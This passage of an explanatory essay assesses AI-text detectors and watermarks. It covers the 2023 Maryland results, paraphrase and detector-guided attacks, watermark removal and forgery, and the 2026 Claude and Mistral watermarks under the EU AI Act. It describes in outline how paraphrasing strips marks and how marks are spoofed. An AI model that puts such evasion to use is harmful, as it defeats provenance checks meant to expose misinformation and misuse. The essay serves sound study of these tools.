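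Krishna and colleagues wrote that detecting AI text by searching stored AI outputs "directly contradicts" the impossibility result and makes the proof inapplicable, because the quality of the AI's prose has no effect on the search. They are right that better prose alone wouldn't defeat this detector, but "contradicts" is too strong because the theorem still holds. The stored outputs give the detector information that isn't in the essay. A person's writing will rarely match a stored text by chance, so the distance between stored texts and human writing is large even when the styles are identical.

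Sadasivan and colleagues had two replies. First, paraphrasing a passage repeatedly cut the search's accuracy from 100 to 25 percent. This can also damage the text, so a student who did it would need to check every fact. In one of their examples, after three rounds, a report on Ireland's under-19 women's football team had become one on Northern Ireland's, and wins over Bulgaria and Greece had become wins over Spain and Scotland.

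Sadasivan and his coauthors also objected that storing users' conversations could seriously invade their privacy. When they had an AI model paraphrase 100 human-written passages and stored the results, the detector flagged all 100 originals as AI text. Someone could frame a student by doing the same with the student's essay. Even without these problems, the detector would miss text from a model that a student runs at home, because no company would have a record of it.

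### How detectors cope with disguised text

Feizi's remark that paraphrasing reduces even the best detector to a coin flip fits some of the detectors his group tested, but not the best one. Sadasivan and colleagues had GPT-2 write 200 news passages and ran them through a small paraphrasing model. DetectGPT's AUROC fell from 96.5 to 59.8 percent, not far above the 50 percent of a coin flip. One version of the paper gives 25.2 percent for this type of detector, which would mean it usually rated the paraphrased AI text as more human than real human text.

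OpenAI's trained detector held up much better. In the final version of the paper, it caught about 92 percent of the paraphrased passages at a 1 percent false positive rate, or 80 percent when the attacker could check rewordings against the detector. Random guessing at that false positive rate would catch 1 percent. An earlier version of the paper gave 80 and 60 percent instead, and the final version's introduction doesn't match its results. The test also favoured the detector, because OpenAI had trained it on GPT-2's output. On text from another model, OPT-1.3B, its result halved, from 96 to 48 percent.

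Krishna and colleagues used a stronger paraphraser and more detectors. With false positives held at 1 percent, paraphrasing cut DetectGPT's detection rate on GPT-2 text from 70 to 5 percent. Some tools also missed most text that had not been paraphrased. On Wikipedia-style passages by GPT-3.5, a much newer model, GPTZero caught 7 percent and OpenAI's 2023 classifier caught 30 percent. Feizi's low opinion of the detectors available that spring was fair, though "coin flip" was wrong for the best result in his own paper.

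By 2025, plain paraphrasing no longer worked against some newer detectors. In *Adversarial Paraphrasing*, Cheng, Sadasivan and colleagues reported that it raised the detection rates of two of them, RADAR and Fast-DetectGPT. Their new attack used one detector's scores to guide the rewording. With detectors set to a 1 percent false-positive rate, the attack cut detection rates by an average of 88 percent, and it also worked on detectors other than the one that guided it. Text quality usually fell only slightly.

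Commercial detectors have the same weakness. Pangram and GPTZero did very well on undisguised text but missed nearly all the abstracts that Karr and colleagues had put through Undetectable AI. The test covered only one rewriting tool and one kind of short text, so it doesn't give a general catch rate, but it supports Sadasivan's view that a determined person can get past detectors.

But beating today's detectors doesn't show that detection is impossible. Sadasivan and colleagues applied their theorem to paraphrasers by comparing how a tool rewords a passage with how people would express the same meaning. Detection is impossible only if the TV between the two is near zero, and it wasn't measured for any of these attacks. A tool may remove the signs that current detectors use and leave others behind. Detection companies can train their detectors on its output, as Cheng and colleagues suggested,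 and the makers of rewriting tools can then adapt. The theorem can't be used to predict who will be ahead at any given time.

### From "impossibility" to "fundamental challenges"

Sadasivan and colleagues changed how they described the theorem without changing the formula. In the 2023 abstract, they called it an "impossibility result". In a later version, they added that detectors wouldn't necessarily become as bad as guessing, though reliable detection might be impossible. In the final version, published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in 2025, they referred to "fundamental challenges" in the presence of an attacker. They also renamed a theorem from "Computational Impossibility Result" to "Computational Hardness Result".

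The new wording is better supported. The attacks defeated many detectors, and capable language models make it easier for attackers to reword text. The old wording would hold only if ordinary AI text became nearly identical to human text, which hasn't happened. A student who pastes in a chatbot's answer unchanged isn't an attacker in this sense, and the theorem gives no reason to expect that detectors will stop catching such essays.

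## Whether watermarks can be trusted to label AI text and curb misinformation

A text watermark can keep AI prose detectable even if, as forecast, it otherwise becomes too human to detect, because the company running the model adds a detectable difference. In 2023, though, Sadasivan and colleagues showed that people could remove a watermark from AI text or forge one in text the AI hadn't written. The watermarks that AI companies adopted in 2026 work well on text that nobody tampers with, but a determined propagandist can still avoid them.

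### Green lists and red lists

The Maryland researchers attacked a watermark design by Kirchenbauer and colleagues. Before the model picks each token, a pseudorandom generator seeded with the previous token splits the vocabulary into a "green list" and a "red list". The software raises the probability of the green tokens, so the model usually picks one. Each new token produces a new split, so no word is always green. Readers don't notice, because most sentences allow several good next words.

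To test a passage, the detector rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens. Suppose half the vocabulary is green each time. People who write without knowing the lists will pick green about half the time, so in a passage of *T* tokens they will use about *T*/2 green ones, with a standard deviation of √*T*/2. The detector's score is the number of standard deviations above that:

*z* = (green tokens − *T*/2) ÷ (√*T*/2).

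In a 300-token passage, a person would use about 150 green tokens, and only 1 percent of human passages would have more than about 170. A watermarked passage with 70 percent green tokens would have 210. Sadasivan and colleagues report that in one test against human-written news articles, the detector for this kind of watermark caught 99.8 percent of AI text at a 1 percent false positive rate.

The design also has an advantage missing from the Maryland critique. Its false positive rate follows from the random choice of green lists, so it shouldn't depend on the writer's style. Someone writing in a second language with a small vocabulary is no more likely than a novelist to use green tokens, as long as the detector doesn't count a repeated phrase many times.

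### Removing the mark

Sadasivan and colleagues had another model paraphrase watermarked passages of about 300 tokens, then paraphrase the results, for up to five rounds. At a 1 percent false positive rate, the share of passages the detector caught fell from 99.3 percent to 9.7 percent. If half the vocabulary was green, that catch rate implies that about 53 percent of the tokens were still green, too small an excess to detect reliably in 300 tokens.

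Paraphrasing did some damage to the text. When people rated how well two paraphrasing models preserved the content, 70 percent of one model's passages and 83 percent of the other's scored 4 or 5 out of 5. A spammer might not bother to correct the errors, and Sadasivan and colleagues noted that an attacker can accept more damage in a social media post than in a news article. Watermark removal is a serious problem for controlling misinformation because the people with the most reason to remove the mark are also the least worried about accuracy.

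Watermarks are harder to remove from longer texts. If 53 percent of the tokens stay green, the same arithmetic gives a detector about an even chance of catching a text of 1,500 tokens and a chance above 90 percent at 4,000. Kirchenbauer and colleagues made this reply, with experiments, in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023). After people had heavily paraphrased watermarked text, the detector needed 800 tokens on average to recognise it at a false positive rate of 0.001 percent, ten times stricter than the limit Feizi wanted for schools. Paraphrasing by hand is a different attack from several rounds by machine, so this doesn't refute the 9.7 percent, but it does show that the figure applies to short passages. The reply holds for essays and long articles, but hardly at all for a 50-word post.

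### Forging the mark

Forgery, or spoofing, creates the opposite error, in which human writing is labeled as AI text. Without access to the secret generator, Sadasivan and colleagues learned enough about a model's hidden lists from its output for a person to write text that tested as watermarked. They worried mainly that AI companies would be blamed if someone wrote an offensive passage and made it look like a particular chatbot's work. Someone could also discredit a true report by rewording it so that it tests as AI-written.

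Honest students have less to fear from deliberate forgery, because a forger would have to rewrite a student's essay and get the new version handed in.

Researchers at ETH Zürich later attacked five green-list watermarks. They forged the mark about 80 percent of the time and removed it about 85 percent of the time, according to MIT Technology Review's *It's easy to tamper with watermarks from AI-generated text* (2024). Feizi told the magazine that the problems his group had found persisted and extended to the most advanced chatbots. He said the work "underscores the importance of exercising caution" before anyone uses such detectors widely. That is a fair reading of the results, and much milder than his comments about images five months earlier.

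### What the companies promised in 2023

In July 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary commitments to the White House. Silicon UK's *AI Firms Agree Safeguards, Including Watermarks For AI Content* reported that they would watermark "text, images, audio and video", but the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) doesn't include text. Its fifth commitment is to develop ways for users to tell whether "audio or visual content" is AI-generated, using watermarks, provenance records (data on where a file came from) or both, and to provide tools for checking whether a company's own systems made a particular piece of content. A second round of commitments that September, set out in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), repeats the "audio or visual" wording.

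Nobody had pledged to watermark text, so the Maryland results on text watermarks didn't show that this pledge would fail. The group's work on images was much more relevant.

### "We broke all of them"

That work appeared in the autumn. Saberi, Sadasivan and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of AI-Image Detectors*, tested several image watermarks, including some that change a picture only slightly. Sadasivan is the second of the seven authors and Feizi the last. Their main attack on the subtle watermarks adds random noise to an image and then has an AI model clean it up. They proved that afterwards, the share of marked images that a detector misses and the share of unmarked images that it wrongly flags must add up to at least

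1 − erf(√*a* · *W* ÷ 2√(2(1 − *a*))).

Here *W* is the distance between marked and unmarked images, *a* falls from 1 to 0 as the attacker adds noise, and erf is a standard function that rises from 0 towards 1. If the watermark barely changes the image, *W* is small and the two error rates add up to nearly 1, which is no better than guessing. In tests on 100 photographs and their marked copies, the attack lowered the AUROC of some subtle watermarks to below 0.65.

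The theorem proves little about watermarks that change the image more, and the noise attack failed against one of these, Tree-Ring. The researchers broke Tree-Ring with a different attack, which cut its AUROC to 0.14, far worse than guessing.

"We don't have any reliable watermarking at this point," Feizi told Wired, speaking about AI images, in an article that TRAILS republished as *Researchers Tested AI Watermarks*. "We broke all of them." For the subtle kind, he added, "There's no hope." These remarks aren't evidence about watermarked text, and the proof doesn't carry over to text either, because it depends on adding noise to an image.

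Saberi and colleagues were less pessimistic in the image paper itself, concluding that designing a robust watermark is "challenging, but not necessarily impossible". Feizi went further in Tech Brew's *Is trying to watermark AI images a losing battle?*, rejecting the idea that an unreliable watermark still provides some information. "It actually provides zero information," he said.

Feizi's statement can't be right in general, because a mark gives no information only if it turns up equally often on AI and human work. Suppose attackers strip it from half of all AI images and forge it on 1 percent of real ones. The mark is then still strong evidence that an image is AI-generated, because it is 50 times as common among AI images as among real ones. The statement could hold for a contested image that a skilled attacker has had time to work on, and such images matter a great deal in an election,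 but most people who post AI images never attack the watermark.

### Breakable but useful

Tom Goldstein, a Maryland colleague of Feizi's who designs watermarks, accepted that sophisticated people would always evade them. "It's OK to have a system that can only detect some things," he told Wired. Jonas Geiping, who worked on the green-list design, objected that a watermark isn't useless just because someone can break it. Both men have a stake in the technology, but people without one made similar arguments. Hany Farid of the University of California, Berkeley, told Wired that nobody expects watermarking to be enough on its own, and that a robust version is part of the solution.

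Nikola Jovanović, one of the ETH Zürich researchers behind the attacks on watermarks, told MIT Technology Review that watermarks were still the most promising way to detect AI content. "If it's better than nothing, it is still useful," he said. His colleague Robin Staab was harsher, saying that the best watermarks of the time fell short of what regulators required.

Sadasivan's view is closer to Jovanović's than to Feizi's. On the 2025 podcast, he described watermarks as useful "as a first layer of security", which would catch people who copy a chatbot's answer unchanged. His experiments are consistent with this, since they all involve someone trying to defeat the detector. This first layer suits a school better than a platform fighting propaganda. Many students will paste in an answer without thinking about watermarks, while the operator of a network of fake accounts can build watermark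 removal into the software once and apply it to every post.

A weak watermark is better than nothing only if people don't take a missing mark as proof that a human wrote the text. If they do, removing the mark makes false text more believable than it would have been without watermarks.

### The law and the new watermarks

In 2023, Sadasivan and colleagues pointed out that watermarks can prevent misuse only if all the major language models use them, since otherwise people will choose one that doesn't. A company acting alone therefore had little to gain. Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act has since changed this by requiring providers to mark AI-generated content, including text, in a machine-detectable form.

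The duty took effect on 2 August 2026. For systems already on the market, a transition period ended on 2 December, according to KIberblick's *Mistral kennzeichnet jetzt seine KI-Ausgaben* (2026). About 190 signatories have joined a code of practice on how to comply. Souverain (2025) notes in *Watermarking Large Language Models in Europe* that the law calls for marks that are "sufficiently reliable, interoperable, effective and robust", and that these words are hard to turn into measurable tests. A mark that five rounds of paraphrasing can remove might pass or fail, depending on how regulators read "sufficiently".

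Anthropic announced in August that its new Claude models would watermark their text, and it has since extended the watermark to many older models. It applies the watermark worldwide because it has no lasting way to limit it to Europe. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reported that OpenAI was still mainly marking images and audio at that point.

Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes a version of SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method that doesn't use green lists. A model ordinarily uses a random number to choose among several suitable next words. Claude's software instead computes that number from a secret key and the last few words. This changes the source of the randomness but not the probabilities the model assigns to words. Someone with the key can later check whether the word choices in a text fit the computed numbers.

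The French company Mistral explains a similar design with coin tosses in *Keyrings and TextOrca*. A run of heads and tails generated by a secret formula looks like any other. But someone who knows the formula can see that 12 tosses in a row match it, which would happen by chance only about once in 4,000 tries.

Mistral reported in December that its detector caught 91 to 95 percent of watermarked outputs of 256 tokens, or roughly 200 words, at a target false positive rate of 0.1 percent. That is a strong result for a passage of this length, but the target is ten times Feizi's limit of 0.01 percent. If the detector's scores follow bell curves of equal width, meeting that limit would lower detection to about 76 to 85 percent, and doubling the length of the text would then raise it to 99 percent or more. Real text may not fit these estimates exactly, since factual passages leave the model fewer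 free choices, but an unedited essay of ordinary length should be easy to catch.

### Which weaknesses remain

The new designs make the most progress on quality and false positives. Green lists distort a model's word choices, which gives companies a reason not to use them. Mistral found no significant difference in quality with its watermark. Its detector calculates a cautious upper estimate of how likely a score is to occur by chance, so it needs no calibration on samples of human writing.

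Watermarks that leave the word probabilities alone should also make one route to forgery harder, though they don't guarantee protection. The ETH researchers worked out the green lists by comparing a model's output with normal text, and that comparison would reveal less about a watermark of this kind. In *Unforgeable Watermarks for Language Models via Robust Signatures*, Lin, Shahabi and Song (2026) write that current schemes give "limited protection against false attribution", and they propose a stronger standard under which attackers couldn't craft false positives.

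A genuine watermark can also mislead. Anthropic says that its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that Claude heavily edited. A translation carries the mark throughout because Claude chose every word. If a student writes an essay in Mandarin and has Claude translate it, the translation would test positive, even though the argument is entirely the student's. Light proofreading leaves much less of the mark because nearly all the words are still the writer's. This could make a watermark fairer than the detectors that flag most lightly corrected essays, but it still can't show who came up with the ideas.

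The companies admit that they have largely not solved the problem of watermark removal. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists heavy editing, paraphrasing, translation and very short passages among the things that can make the mark undetectable. KIberblick reports that Mistral's watermark survives copying, printing and screenshots but weakens under the same kinds of rewriting. The main finding from 2023 therefore still applies to the products of 2026, although the 9.7 percent figure may not, because it comes from an older design.

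Access to the detectors is another problem. As Stellman (2026) points out in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)*, most people can't check a text for Claude's watermark. Anthropic offers its detector only to eligible organisations, including regulators, fact-checkers and educational bodies. Mistral has opened a public checking page, which is more useful to ordinary readers but also lets cheats reword a text until the watermark is no longer detected.

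Each detector also recognises only its own company's key, so a teacher who doesn't know which chatbot a student might have used would have to try several, and the false positives add up. Ten detectors that each wrongly flag 0.1 percent of honest essays would together flag about 1 percent.

Much AI text will carry no watermark. Mistral's *Content authenticity and detection tools for generative AI transparency* explains that marking is always on in Vibe, its assistant, but off by default for customers who use its models through their own software. Some of these customers may add a different watermark, as Mistral expects, but someone building a network of fake accounts can leave the setting off. Monash Lens' *It's not cheating, it's quiet efficiency* adds that companies outside the EU's reach will probably keep offering unmarked text, and that people can download open-weight models and run them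 on their own machines. The condition that Sadasivan and colleagues set in 2023 is closer to being met for the big commercial chatbots, but not for the tools a propagandist would choose.

Neither Sadasivan nor Feizi appears to have commented publicly on the 2026 text watermarks, though a passing remark would be easy to miss. Daniel Susser of Cornell University has suggested a different use for the marks. He told CNN's Harmeet Kaur, in *What does it mean to put a 'watermark' on AI text?*, that they could help measure how much AI text is circulating, much as testing wastewater shows how far a virus has spread without identifying who has it. The count would be a minimum, because it would miss unmarked and reworded text. But an occasional false positive would only make the estimate slightly less accurate, and no individual would be accused because of it.
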